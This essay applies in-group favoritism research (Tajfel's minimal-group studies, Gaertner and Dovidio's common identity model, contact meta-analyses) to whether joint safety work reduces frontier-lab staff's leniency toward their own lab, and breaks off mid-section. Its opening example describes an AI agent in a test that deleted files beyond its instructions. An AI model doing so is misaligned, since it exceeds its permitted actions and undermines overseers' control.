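# Can Cross-Lab Safety Work Reduce AI Researchers' Favoritism Toward Their Own Lab?

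## Why staff may favor their own lab, and what a larger group could change

In-group favoritism is the tendency to judge or treat members of one's own group better than outsiders. Social psychologists have studied it in experiments since the late 1960s, and one of their proposals for reducing it is to get members of rival groups to see themselves as a single larger group. That proposal applies naturally to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These labs compete for customers, for a small pool of researchers and for the lead in capability. Their safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study how to keep AI systems doing what their developers intend, and investigate incidents. These staff sometimes test a rival's models, meet at the same conferences and change employers, and some may come to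 feel loyal to the field as well as to their company.

Suppose a safety researcher at one of these labs reads two incident reports. In her own lab's report, an AI agent in a test environment deleted files that its instructions did not cover, and staff noticed two days later. A rival lab's report describes nearly the same incident, also noticed after two days. She concludes that her colleagues had an unlucky gap in their monitoring and closed it fast, but that the rival's staff missed the problem because they were rushing. She bears the rival no ill will, and if asked, she would sincerely say she had judged both labs by the same standard.

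Psychologists call the group a person counts as "us" her in-group, and one she counts as "them" an out-group. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, describe in-group bias as favoring the in-group over the out-group "in evaluations and behavior". Own-lab favoritism is a form of this bias in which people judge their employer more kindly than a rival lab on the same facts.

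It is hard to test whether a researcher judges her own lab and another lab differently on the same facts, because she often knows more about her own. She may know that the engineer on duty was new, or that a proper review followed, and that knowledge could make a kinder verdict on her own lab correct. *With Malice Toward None and Charity for Some* (Greenwald and Pettigrew, 2014) opens with a similar case. A manager has to grade two employees, Sylvia and Robert, whose equally good work falls between two marks. Because their daughters go to school together, the manager knows that Sylvia missed work to look after a sick child. Robert also missed days, but the manager never learned why. Sylvia gets the higher mark and eventually a promotion. The manager has both a personal tie to Sylvia and more information about her, so it is hard to say which one raised her grade. The difference matters for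 AI labs because cross-lab work could give researchers more information about each other's labs without changing whom they count as "us".

### Favoritism without hostility

The story involves no dislike of Robert, and favoritism in general does not require dislike of outsiders. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, describes a study that she and Donald Campbell made of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as trustworthiness and honesty, but the correlation between a group's regard for itself and the distance it kept from outsiders was about zero. One informant said, "we have our ways and they have their ways." This result counts against an older view, which Brewer traces to William Graham Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that loyalty within a group and contempt for outsiders grow together.

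Loyalty to one's own group can become tied to hostility toward another when people feel threatened. Brewer cites work by Duckitt and Mphuthing, who found that Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group thought worse of Afrikaners, whom they saw as in conflict with their group. How strongly they identified was unrelated to their view of English-speaking Whites. So the same people's loyalty can come with hostility toward one out-group but not another, depending on what they think is at stake between the groups.

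Greenwald and Pettigrew go further, arguing that in the present-day United States favoritism causes more discrimination than hostility does. They cite a telephone experiment that Samuel Gaertner and Leonard Bickman published in 1971. Callers with recognizably Black or White accents called strangers in Brooklyn, pretending to have a wrong number. They said that their car had broken down and they had spent their last coin, and asked the stranger to call the garage for them. White recipients did so for 65% of White callers and 53% of Black callers. Black callers got help less often, though nobody attacked them. Greenwald and Pettigrew admit that researchers have seldom tested the link between favoritism and discrimination directly, so their ranking of the two causes rests on several kinds of indirect evidence, and it concerns race in one country.

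Staff who praise a competitor's papers and have friends there can still give their own employer the benefit of the doubt, so friendly relations between labs are weak evidence for or against favoritism. Asking staff may not help much either, because people are unlikely to report a preference as a bias if they think it is fair. Greenwald and Pettigrew report a finding by Platow and Van Knippenberg that people tend to think it fair for a group member to favor a fellow member over an outsider.

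### The minimal-group experiments

An obvious explanation for the researcher's two verdicts is that her salary, shares and friends are all on one side. Psychologists had good reason to explain favoritism by such stakes, since Muzafer Sherif's summer-camp studies had shown how readily a contest over prizes sets groups against each other. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how much favoritism would remain if he removed all such stakes.

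*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reports experiments with schoolboys in their mid-teens. The first series had sixty-four boys (Age of the Sage, *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*) and the second had forty-eight (Age of the Sage, *discrimination between social groups study*). The boys did a trivial task, either guessing how many dots had flashed on a screen or choosing which paintings they preferred from pairs by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, supposedly based on his answers, but the assignment was random (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, *Minimal Group Effect*). Although the boys knew each other from school, none knew who else was in his group.

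Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group name. He could never give money to himself. He made each division by picking one column from a printed grid, which was designed so that different columns served different motives. Brown's textbook *Prejudice* reproduces two of these grids.

In the first grid, the Klee member's reward falls from 18 to 5 while the Kandinsky member's rises from 5 to 18. Every column adds up to 23, so a boy can shift money between the two but cannot increase the total. The fairest columns split it 12 to 11. On average, boys chose a point between 14 to 9 and 13 to 10 in favor of their own group, a clear bias but far short of the 18 to 5 they could have chosen.

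In the second grid, boys could put their own group ahead only by giving it fewer points than they could have. The columns run from 19 points for a Kandinsky member and 25 for a Klee member to 7 and 1. A Kandinsky boy who only wanted the most for his own group would choose 19 and 25. The average choice lay between 13 for each and 12 against 11, so boys gave up 6 or 7 points for a fellow member to keep 12 to 14 points from the other group. Brown interprets this as a wish to come out ahead, even if it means getting less. The grid alone is fairly weak evidence for that, because a boy who cared only about fairness would also have chosen 13 each. Tajfel and Turner describe a comparison that gives better evidence. When boys divided money between two members of the other group, they chose less generous columns than when they divided it between two members of their own. Giving more would have taken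 nothing from their own group, and fairness between the two recipients cannot explain the difference.

An early objection was that the boys may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for and supplied it. Tajfel and Turner answer that, in reports after the sessions, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and those few did not always act on it. Tajfel also asked why the boys should have expected the experimenters to want competition, when they could as easily have imagined a test of cooperation or fairness. This reply partly concedes the objection, since it leaves open that the boys had learned from their culture how groups should behave and that the experiment prompted them to act on it. Whether the habit is learned or innate matters little here, provided that adults in technology companies have it too.

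Decent evidence suggests that the effect is general. Billig and Tajfel found it again when they told participants that chance had decided the groups, and Brown counts more than 20 replications in several countries. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues stress that most of the samples were university students in rich countries. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) had a broader sample of 1,850 participants, who chose repeatedly between keeping more for themselves and giving up a little so that another player got much more. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's group, and the preference appeared in every country. This was not a pure minimal-group test, because each participant had first competed against an out-group member for a bonus. The favoritism was also larger among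 participants with generous dispositions. If that carries over, researchers who went into safety work out of concern for other people are no less prone to it.

Most of these experiments had people hand out money, but someone who reads an incident report hands out blame. Brewer holds that the bias nearly disappears when people have to distribute costs or penalties, because they are willing to favor their own side but reluctant to harm the other. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, drawing on a 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, find mixed evidence, with a few studies confirming this asymmetry and others finding no sign of it. Tajfel and colleagues used penalties as well as rewards in their first series of experiments and found favoritism. If people are reluctant to harm the other side, the researcher would be too lenient toward her own lab but not unduly harsh toward the rival.

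### From a painter's name to an employer

Tajfel and Turner built a theory on these results. Social identity is their term for the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with other relevant groups. The theory predicts more bias against similar groups, because they are more relevant for comparison. Turner tested this with 144 male undergraduates in groups of three, who discussed a topic and then rated their own and another group's performance. The arts students believed that verbal intelligence was important for them, and they were more biased than the science students, who did not think it important for themselves. On some measures, bias was also greater against a group of the same kind. Tajfel and Turner call the data "relatively complex".

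Employers are groups in this sense. Ashforth and Mael (1989) brought the theory into management research in *Social identity theory and the organization*. They described organizational identification, the degree to which people define themselves by their employer, as a perception of oneness with the group. Its sources include the group's distinctiveness, its prestige and the salience of out-groups. Its effects include support for the institutions that embody the identity and stereotyped views of oneself and others. Thirty-five years later, in *Back to the Future*, they wrote that they would now give less space to cognition and more to feeling. If they are right, a new group label may not be enough to loosen someone's attachment to an employer.

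By these criteria, favoritism seems likely to be strong at a frontier lab, though this is an inference from studies of other groups. Few employers are more distinctive or prestigious, and staff are always aware of rival labs, which build similar products and recruit similar people. Safety staff care most about safety, as Turner's arts students did about verbal intelligence. Pechar and Kranton's meta-analysis found more bias when people believed they had chosen their group or shared its fate, and when experimenters primed them with loyalty, competitiveness or the idea that the out-group was immoral. Egalitarian norms reduced the bias. Lab staff choose their employer, and many own part of it. The belief that the out-group is immoral may be the most relevant factor, because a safety researcher can easily come to see a rival lab as reckless, sometimes correctly.

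### Three claims that need separate evidence

The hope that cross-lab work will make staff fairer depends on three claims. The first is that such work happens and reaches the staff whose judgment is in question. The second is that it builds a field-wide safety identity, meaning they come to see themselves as people who work on AI safety, whatever their employer. The third is that this identity weakens their favoritism toward their own lab.

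Each of these can hold without the next. Two labs could exchange test results through their lawyers and a shared folder without changing how their researchers feel about each other. Staff could also feel a strong bond with the whole field and still regard their own lab as its best member, which would leave the two verdicts on the incident reports unchanged. Fairness might also improve without a shared identity. Greenwald and Pettigrew note that highly structured job interviews reduce or remove the advantage that applicants get from resembling the interviewer. A fixed form for grading incidents might likewise reduce or remove the advantage that staff give their own lab.

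The claims also need different evidence. Public records can show that joint work took place, and a survey could show whether people identify with the field. To test the effect on favoritism, someone would have to give staff at several labs the same incident report with the lab's name switched, then compare the grades given by people who had done joint work with those given by people who had not. No published study appears to have done this with staff at frontier labs. Research on other groups is less helpful than one would expect, because most of it did not measure favoritism. Greenwald and Pettigrew reviewed the 1,351 tests in the main meta-analysis of contact between groups and found none that had measured favor toward the in-group as an outcome. Those tests measured attitudes toward the out-group, but a researcher might come to like a rival lab more and still judge her own more leniently.

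There are five competing views of what cross-lab work could achieve. The first is that people who come to see former rivals as "us", a change known as recategorization, extend to them the favor they used to keep for their own side. Dovidio and Gaertner, in *Reducing Prejudice*, are among the main proponents of this view. The second is that cooperation and personal acquaintance matter more, and may reduce bias whether or not anyone adopts a new group label. The third, known as dual identity, is that staff will be fairest if they keep their attachment to their lab within the larger group, since a threat to a valued identity can make bias worse. The fourth is that competition for customers, researchers and the lead in capability produces the favoritism, so a common identity will not remove it while that competition continues. The fifth is that a shared safety identity might work among the labs,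 but would make staff less fair to critics, academics and regulators outside the group.

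## The case for one shared identity

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio accept that people favor whoever they count as "us", and they propose widening that group so the favoritism extends to more people. In their common ingroup identity model, features of a situation change how people picture the groups in it, which changes how they feel about one another and, in turn, how they behave.

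Dovidio, Gaertner and Kawakami (2003), in *Intergroup Contact*, name several features of contact that can lead members of different groups to see themselves as one group, including dependence on each other for success, equal status, and norms of equal treatment. The psychologist Gordon Allport had already recommended these as conditions for useful contact between groups. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, in *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, add that drawing people's attention to a group they already share, such as a school, company or nation, or to their common goals and fate, can have the same effect.

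The next link is how people see the groups. Suppose that six engineers, three from each of two labs, have spent a week testing a model together. They may now see themselves as one team, as two lab teams on the same side (a dual identity), or as six individuals whose employers hardly matter, or they may still see two separate teams. Psychologists call the change from two groups to one recategorization and the change from two groups to separate individuals decategorization.

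Gaertner and Dovidio expected both changes to reduce bias, but in opposite ways. They relied on Brewer's 1979 argument that forming a group draws its members closer to oneself and leaves outsiders about as far away as before. If she is right, thinking of the six engineers as one group should bring the three from the other lab closer and raise opinions of them. Thinking of everyone as an individual should move one's own colleagues back to the distance of strangers and lower opinions of them.

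Many theories hold that cooperation makes people like each other. Gaertner and Dovidio's model is distinctive in holding that it does so at least partly because people who cooperate start to see themselves as one group. If that is right, getting people to see themselves as one group should reduce bias even without cooperation, and cooperation should reduce bias less when people still see two groups.

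### The 1989 experiment

Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tested both routes on 360 undergraduates at the University of Delaware. Each session had six students of the same sex, split into two groups of three in separate rooms. The students imagined that their plane had crashed in the woods of northern Minnesota in mid-January, and had to rank ten salvaged items, such as a gun and a can of shortening, by survival value. They first worked alone, then each group invented a name for itself, discussed the problem for up to five minutes and agreed on a ranking.

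The experimenters then brought the two groups together in one of three ways, with 20 sessions, or 120 students, for each.

| | Two groups (control) | One group | Separate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | One table, each group on its own side | One table, members of the two groups alternating | Six tables, backs to the center of the room |
| Name | The two original group names | One new name for all six | A nickname for each person |
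| Task | Explain each group's ranking to the other | Agree on a single ranking | Explain one's own ranking to the other five |
| Chance to win $10 | For the better group of three | For all six, if they beat another six | For the best individual answer |
| News of the result | After the ratings | A win, announced before the ratings | After the ratings |

Most students saw the six of them as the experimenters intended. When asked what the six had felt like, 72% in the one-group condition said one group, 80% in the control condition said two groups, and 68% in the remaining condition said separate individuals. Each student then rated each of the other five from 1 to 7 on how likable, honest, cooperative and valuable to the discussion they were, and named the person they would elect as leader if the emergency were real. The table gives the average of the four ratings.

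| Condition | Rating of original group | Rating of other group | Gap | Leader votes for original group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 | 62% |
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 | 44% |
| Separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 | 65% |

Compared with the control condition, the gap was about two-thirds smaller among students who had merged into one group and about 45% smaller among students treated as individuals. The difference between those two gaps was not statistically reliable, but the two conditions clearly differed in how the gap narrowed. Students in the one-group condition rated the other three higher than control students did, and rated their own three about the same. Students in the separate-individuals condition rated their own three much lower. They also rated the other three somewhat lower, which Gaertner and colleagues had not expected.

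The honesty rating is probably the most relevant of the four for lab staff, because so much of what one lab knows about another comes from what the other chooses to publish. In the control condition, students rated their own group's honesty at 6.13 and the other group's at 5.76. Merging the groups raised the other group's rating to 5.98 and left their own group's almost unchanged. Splitting everyone up lowered their own group's rating to 5.78 and hardly changed the other group's. Both treatments nearly closed the gap, but students rated both groups as more honest after merging than after splitting.

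When students voted for a leader, some voted for themselves, most often in the separate-individuals condition, so Gaertner and colleagues recounted without those votes. Two of the remaining five candidates came from a student's original group, so unbiased voting would have given them 40% of the votes. They got 37% in the one-group condition, 53% in the control condition and 54% in the separate-individuals condition. Students in the last condition no longer rated their old teammates so much higher, but they still preferred them as leaders. Gaertner and colleagues suggest that these students had never watched the others work in a group, or feared that a leader from the other group would favor its members.

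These effects were modest, and the participants were strangers who had known each other for less than an hour. Even in the control condition, the gap was half a point on a seven-point scale, and students rated everybody well above the middle. The result for one group against two was statistically stronger (p below 0.01) than the result for separate individuals against two groups (p below 0.05). A researcher with five years at a lab, shares in it and a reputation tied to it has much stronger ties to set aside than these students had.

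### Whether the picture does the work

Students in the one-group condition sat at a mixed table and shared a name, but they also cooperated for a prize and heard that they had won it, while control students competed, as the table of conditions shows. Gaertner and colleagues acknowledge that any of these differences might have produced the result. People who have just won may feel warmly toward whoever is nearby, and people may like those who help them get what they want, regardless of which group they think those people belong to. Sherif explained his summer-camp studies in a similar way, since he thought the relation between the groups' goals drove how they felt about each other.

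Gaertner and colleagues have a decent answer on the prize. Good cheer from winning should have raised students' ratings of their own three as well, and it did not. On cooperation they point to an earlier experiment of their own, in which two groups always cooperated and only the seating varied. Students who sat in alternating places felt more like one group and gave fewer of their leader votes to their own side, although the effect on how much they liked the others was only a tendency. They also cite Worchel and colleagues, who had cooperating groups wear laboratory coats. Groups in coats of different colors showed more bias than groups in matching ones. (Conference badges that print an employer under each name may be doing something similar to the coats, though nobody seems to have checked.)

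Students in the one-group condition all had the same seats, task and prize, but those who felt more strongly that the six were one group tended to show less bias. The correlation was weak, at -0.18, and accounted for about 3% of the differences in bias between students. It was stronger across whole sessions, at -0.39. Among the separate individuals, the correlation was -0.24 for students but there was none across sessions, so the evidence that decategorization reduced bias is weaker. These correlations don't show whether feeling like one group reduced bias or the reverse, since a student who happened to like the other three may have felt part of one group as a result.

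In *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990) again brought together two groups of three, but separately varied whether the setting suggested one group or two and whether the groups cooperated. Without cooperation, students whose setting suggested one group felt more like one and were less biased. When the setting suggested two groups, cooperation made students feel more like one group, and bias fell. This supports the model much better than the 1989 result does, because seeing themselves as one group changed students' bias without a shared task or prize to explain it. The claim that cooperation reduces bias by making people feel like one group is less secure, since it depends on a statistical analysis of feelings that the experimenters measured but did not directly control.

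Cooperation probably reduces bias in other ways too. In *Reducing intergroup bias*, Gaertner, Dovidio and colleagues (1999) separated two parts of cooperation, interaction and common fate, meaning that the groups would win or lose together. Interaction reduced bias in students' ratings. Among groups that were already interacting, common fate was associated with less bias in students' facial reactions when members of the two groups spoke. Interaction also set off several processes, including decategorization. Frontier labs have a kind of common fate, because a serious accident at one could bring public anger and regulation on all. If these results apply to lab staff, just knowing that they share this risk would reduce bias in their stated opinions less than working with people from the other lab would.

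### From ratings to behavior

People who rate a group more favorably do not necessarily treat its members better. Dovidio and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which White participants' prejudice and discriminatory behavior correlated at only 0.32. So it matters whether people who come to see their rivals as part of a shared group also treat them differently.

In one of the group's experiments, experimenters told students they were "overestimators" or "underestimators", supposedly two personality types, and had them work with others of their type. They then led some students to see the two types as one group and others to see them as two. Each student, alone, then heard a tape of someone who had fallen ill and could not finish a project. Students could help by putting up posters to recruit participants for it. Those who still saw two groups agreed to put up an average of 4.83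 posters for someone of their own type and 2.25 for someone of the other. Those who saw one group agreed to put up 3.08 for someone of their own type and 3.92 for someone of the other.

Dovidio and colleagues take this as support for the model, and bias against the outsiders did disappear. But help for a student's own type dropped by 1.75 posters while help for the other type rose by 1.67. Averaged over the two kinds of recipient, students offered about 3.5 posters whether they saw one group or two. Recategorization seems to have moved help from old teammates to former outsiders without adding any. This is in some tension with the 1989 finding that a merger leaves regard for one's own side intact. The difference may be that posters take time and regard doesn't. A lab's researchers would likewise have to take time from checking their own safety results to check a rival's.

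A field experiment led by Jason Nier tested the idea on people with longer-standing loyalties. Before a football game between the University of Delaware and Westchester State University, Black and White interviewers wearing a hat from one of the two universities asked fans for an interview about food. White fans agreed to 59% of requests from Black interviewers in their own university's hat and 36% of requests from Black interviewers in the rival's. With White interviewers the figures were 44% and 37%, a difference too small to be reliable. The sample of Black fans was too small to draw conclusions about them. Sharing a university made White fans more willing to help a person of another race, at an event where university affiliation mattered. But the favor was only a short interview, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted after the game.

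There is also some evidence that a shared identity encourages restraint. Roderick Kramer and Marilynn Brewer had students and non-students from the same city draw on a common resource. When it ran short, people prompted to think about their shared city conserved more of it than people prompted to think about the difference between students and non-students. This is closer to what many people hope for from the labs, where restraint by one company achieves little unless the others join in. However, nobody in the experiment had an employer that would lose customers by holding back.

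### Schools, banks and a mail-order company

Gaertner and several colleagues also tested the model on groups with real histories. They surveyed students at a multiethnic high school in the United States and executives whose banks had merged. In both places, people who saw better conditions for contact between the groups tended to see them more as a single group, and those who saw a single group tended to show less bias. Of the groups psychologists have studied this way, the bank executives resemble lab staff most closely, because they were well-paid professionals whose new colleagues had worked for a competitor.

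These surveys by Gaertner and colleagues are correlational, so warm feelings may have produced the sense of unity, or something else, such as a good principal, may have produced both. The bank study is also a poor guide to joint work between labs. A merger puts former competitors in one company, whether or not they identify with it, while staff at two frontier labs who test each other's models still work for competing companies.

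Koschate (2008), in *United We Stand*, ran a later workplace test with 281 employees from 49 departments of a German mail-order company. Employees who reported better contact with another department showed less bias against it and were more willing to cooperate and help. As the model predicts, a feeling of belonging to one group statistically accounted for the link between contact and both cooperation and opinions of the other department. But the relation between that feeling and bias depended on how typical of the company employees thought their own department was.

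Koschate then followed 57 members of student project groups over time. Good contact again went with less bias and more helpful behavior, but this time a sense of being one group did not explain the effect. The sample was small for detecting an indirect effect, so this result does not refute the model. Still, the best-supported claim is that good contact helps, since the shared-group explanation held up in only one of the two studies. Koschate also found early signs that cooperation improved most when people first got to know each other as individuals, then noticed each other's groups, and only then came to see themselves as one group.

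The model has had mixed results among children too. *Little "We's"* describes school sessions that brought together 113 White and 111 Black children aged eight to ten. The organizers stressed one national group, two ethnic groups within the nation, or only two ethnic groups. Stressing one national group improved White children's intentions toward the other group, but Black children's intentions improved when the sessions stressed two groups within one nation. If status produces that difference, staff at the largest labs might embrace a common identity more readily than staff at smaller ones, who may suspect that identifying with "the field" means adopting the market leader's habits.

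### What the model predicts for lab staff

Any prediction about staff at frontier labs is an inference from studies of students, fans, bankers and children, but it is specific. If joint work leads the researcher who read the two incident reports to see the two labs' safety staff as one group, she should grade the rival lab more kindly and her own about as before. If it leads her to see only individuals, her grade for her own lab should fall. To tell these apart, an experiment that switches the lab's name on an incident report would also need a version with no name, as a baseline for showing which grade had moved.

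Whether a researcher sees the two labs as one group probably depends on how they organize the work. In a joint evaluation, labs run their safety tests on each other's models. If each lab's team works from its own office, writes its own report and sends it to the other lab for comment, the arrangement is close to the 1989 control condition, in which each group kept its name and explained its answer to the other, and bias was greatest. To match the one-group condition, the labs would need a mixed team, one set of findings under a common name, and credit that they could only earn together. Labs have reasons to prefer separate teams, even though these may do the least to reduce favoritism, because a mixed team would expose trade secrets and unreleased systems to a competitor and make both labs share blame for mistakes.

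A shared identity seems to reduce bias even without an outside opponent. The merged students in 1989 believed they were competing against another group of six, but in the 1990 experiment, students whose setting suggested they were one group also showed less bias without a contest.

Dovidio and colleagues acknowledge that a common identity can be difficult to sustain once people leave the setting that produced it. A researcher might spend two weeks of the year on a mixed team and the other fifty at her own company, where every meeting reminds her whom she works for. People may also resist a common identity that seems to erase a group they value.

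The last difficulty is that goodwill toward a few colleagues may not extend to the rest of their lab. Gaertner and Dovidio themselves proposed that when people see only one group, they may warm more to the former outsiders they work with, but they also stop connecting those individuals with the rest of the other group. Our researcher might come to trust three engineers from the rival lab completely and think of them as "safety people". But the next incident report will come from dozens of that lab's staff she has never met, and she may well still see it as a rival's report.

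### How a smaller gap can hide larger errors

The discussion so far has treated a smaller gap as an improvement, but the two ways of narrowing it may not be equally good for judgment. Suppose that staff at Lab A rate the quality of their own lab's safety work at 8 out of 10 and a rival's at 5, while well-informed outsiders rate both at 5. If the outsiders are right, the staff rate their own lab 3 points too high and the rival correctly, so their average error is 1.5 points.

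If working with the rival lab's staff leads Lab A's staff to recategorize, they might still give their own lab 8 and raise the rival from 5 to 7. If it leads them to decategorize, they might lower their own lab to 6 and leave the rival at 5.

| Lab A staff's ratings | Own lab | Rival | Gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint work | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| After recategorization | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2.5 |
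| After decategorization | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The gap falls from 3 to 1 in both groups, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate judgment. The recategorized staff now overrate both labs instead of one, while the decategorized staff rate both almost accurately. A survey that measured only favoritism would not detect this difference.

The example simplifies the 1989 results of Gaertner and colleagues, in which students whose groups were merged raised their opinion of the other group, and students who were separated lowered their opinion of their own. The researchers had no independent measure of how honest or cooperative each person was, so they could not tell which students' opinions were more accurate. Their results show only how evenly students regarded the two groups.

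The result would reverse if both labs deserved an 8. The original error would again be 1.5, but recategorization would cut it to 0.5 and decategorization would raise it to 2.5. If Lab A deserved its 8 and the rival its 5, the staff's original ratings were correct. Narrowing the gap would then be a mistake, because either kind of joint work would introduce an average error of 1.

Which of these cases is most realistic depends on whether people overrate their own lab or underrate the rival. Research on favoritism without hostility suggests that they overrate their own, which is the case where recategorization works worst. Recategorization would also do the most harm where labs rely on each other to find faults. A tester who has no fondness for a competitor has a motive to report its model's failures. If she comes to see the competitor's staff as her own people, she may start to explain those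 failures as bad luck, as she already does with her own lab's.

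## The case for contact

Gaertner and Dovidio hold that cooperation reduces bias largely by changing whom people count as "us". Supporters of the older contact hypothesis think getting to know members of the other group can reduce bias by itself. If they are right, the researcher who read the two incident reports would judge the rival lab more fairly once she knew some of its staff, even if she still thought of them as competitors. In Koschate's study of student project groups, good contact was associated with less bias, and a sense of being one group did not explain the association, which fits this view.

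Gordon Allport proposed the contact hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* in 1954. He did not expect all contact to help. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) lists the four conditions that psychologists have taken from his book: the groups have equal status in the situation where they meet, they share a goal, they have to cooperate to reach it, and authorities, law or custom support the contact. Two labs' safety teams that tested a model together would meet these conditions if neither team could overrule the other, both wanted to find the model's dangerous behavior, neither could finish without the other's tools, and executives at both companies openly backed the work. A small lab's team could have equal status within the project even if the other lab were the market leader and employed ten times as many people.

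Thomas Pettigrew, a student of Allport's, argued in 1998 that people also need the chance to become friends. Friendship takes repeated meetings, so a one-day workshop could meet all of Allport's conditions without giving anyone that chance. Pettigrew also described how contact changes people. They learn that some of their beliefs about the other group were wrong, bring their attitudes into line with their friendlier behavior, make friends, and reconsider their own group's norms. The last of these may matter most for own-lab favoritism. A researcher who learns that a rival lab reviews every incident within a day may start to wonder why her own lab takes two weeks.

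In *How Does Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?* (2008), Pettigrew and Linda Tropp compared three explanations across many earlier studies: contact increases knowledge of the other group, reduces anxiety about dealing with its members, and increases empathy. They found support for all three, but knowledge mattered least. If that holds for lab staff, swapping technical reports would do less than spending time together. Knowledge could matter more for them than in studies of prejudice, though, because part of a researcher's leniency toward her own lab comes from knowing its circumstances.

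### How large the effect is

Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, had already combined the results of 515 studies covering more than 250,000 people in 38 countries. People with more contact tended to be less prejudiced, and the correlation was negative in 94% of the studies. The mean correlation was about -0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in prejudice between people. The effect was about as large for opinions of the whole out-group as for opinions of the people met, and it extended to groups not involved in the contact. Contact also helped where Allport's conditions were missing, though there was some evidence that it helped more where they were present.

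Most of these studies did not assign contact at random, so people who already liked the other group may have sought out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp found, however, that the experiments in their sample showed a stronger relationship, at -0.33.

Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, found 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ), close to the 0.43 that Pettigrew and Tropp's correlation converts to. Paluck and her colleagues nevertheless called their results "much more equivocal". Contact had substantially weaker effects on ethnic and racial prejudice, which only 11 of the studies addressed. Less precise studies also reported larger effects, as one would expect if researchers tend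 not to publish small studies that found nothing. In the three studies whose researchers had published their analysis plan beforehand, the average effect was 0.016, practically zero.

Lowe, an economist at the University of British Columbia, dealt with this problem by starting from public registries, where researchers post their plans before running an experiment. He found results for 41 registered experiments with 39,623 participants and counted only the outcomes the researchers had named in advance as primary. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations when only contact differed between the groups, and 0.13 when contact came with something else, such as job training. An effect of 0.08 is like raising the share of people who answer yes to a question from 50% to 54%.

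The newest review, Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice: A Meta-Analysis and Experiment on the Contact Hypothesis* (2026), is more favorable. It covers 61 papers on randomized, in-person contact, whether or not the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect (standard deviations) | Registered studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly not randomized | 0.43 | not separated |
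| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomized studies with delayed outcomes | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Lowe | 41 registered experiments, some online | 0.08 (contact alone), 0.13 (contact plus other help) | the same |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomized, in-person contact | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Clochard also found signs that researchers had selected favorable results, but the average stayed clearly above zero after correction. The two recent reviews' averages from registered studies are fairly close, at 0.15 and 0.08. Some of the difference comes from which outcomes each economist counted. When Lowe applied his rules to 13 studies that were also in an earlier version of Clochard's review, he got an average of 0.04, compared with Clochard's 0.12. The averages from registered studies seem the better guide, so contact probably helps, but much less than the 2006 review suggested.

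If staff ratings of a rival lab's safety work have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, contact would raise the average rating by 0.16 points using Lowe's lower figure, or by 0.3 using Clochard's figure for registered studies. In the earlier example of Lab A, staff rated their own lab 3 points above the rival. By these estimates, contact of the usual kind would close at most about a tenth of that gap.

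Contact is usually brief, however. The median length in Lowe's sample was one hour, and in half of the experiments each participant met only one member of the other group. Longer contact did not predict larger effects, so a few weeks of joint work may not do much better. In two Norwegian experiments, recruits shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, more than a thousand hours together. They had equal rank and common goals, and officers enforced cooperation. Those who roomed with ethnic minorities thought better of immigrants' work ethic afterward, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Men who roomed with women had more egalitarian attitudes at first, but the difference was gone six months later.

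### Whether Allport's conditions matter

Boot camp met all of Allport's conditions about as well as any setting could, and the effects were still small. Across Lowe's sample, the 14 in-person experiments that met all four conditions did slightly worse than the rest. Clochard recruited people online to rate how well each experiment met the conditions, from 0 to 100, and no experiment scored above 90 on any of them. Experiments with more pleasant encounters and stronger backing from authorities tended to have larger effects, but those with more strongly shared goals had smaller ones. Neither equal status nor the chance of friendship made a reliable difference.

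These comparisons are weak evidence against the conditions, because experiments that give participants a common goal differ in many other ways from those that don't. Clochard suggests that researchers may have written up experiments without common goals only when the effects were strong. Varying one condition within a single experiment is more informative, and the few researchers who have done so tend to find that the condition helps. In Mexico, Greene and colleagues had supporters of opposing parties spend ten minutes on a joint task. They told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally toward the reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only in the equal pairs. A joint evaluation in which one lab designs the tests and the other only supplies a model might likewise produce goodwill that fades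 quickly.

In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Some teams did assembly-line work that required constant coordination, and others did tasks that workers could mostly do alone. Mixing the teams lowered output on the assembly-line work but not on the other tasks. However, it tended to improve the Hindu workers' attitudes toward Muslims only in the teams that had to coordinate. If this carries over to labs, it is another reason to expect little from joint evaluations in which each lab's team works on its own.

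### Teammates and opponents

Staff at two frontier labs who work on a joint project still compete outside it. Most contact experiments involve groups that aren't competing in this way, so the most useful ones for this question come from sport, where experimenters can assign teammates and opponents.

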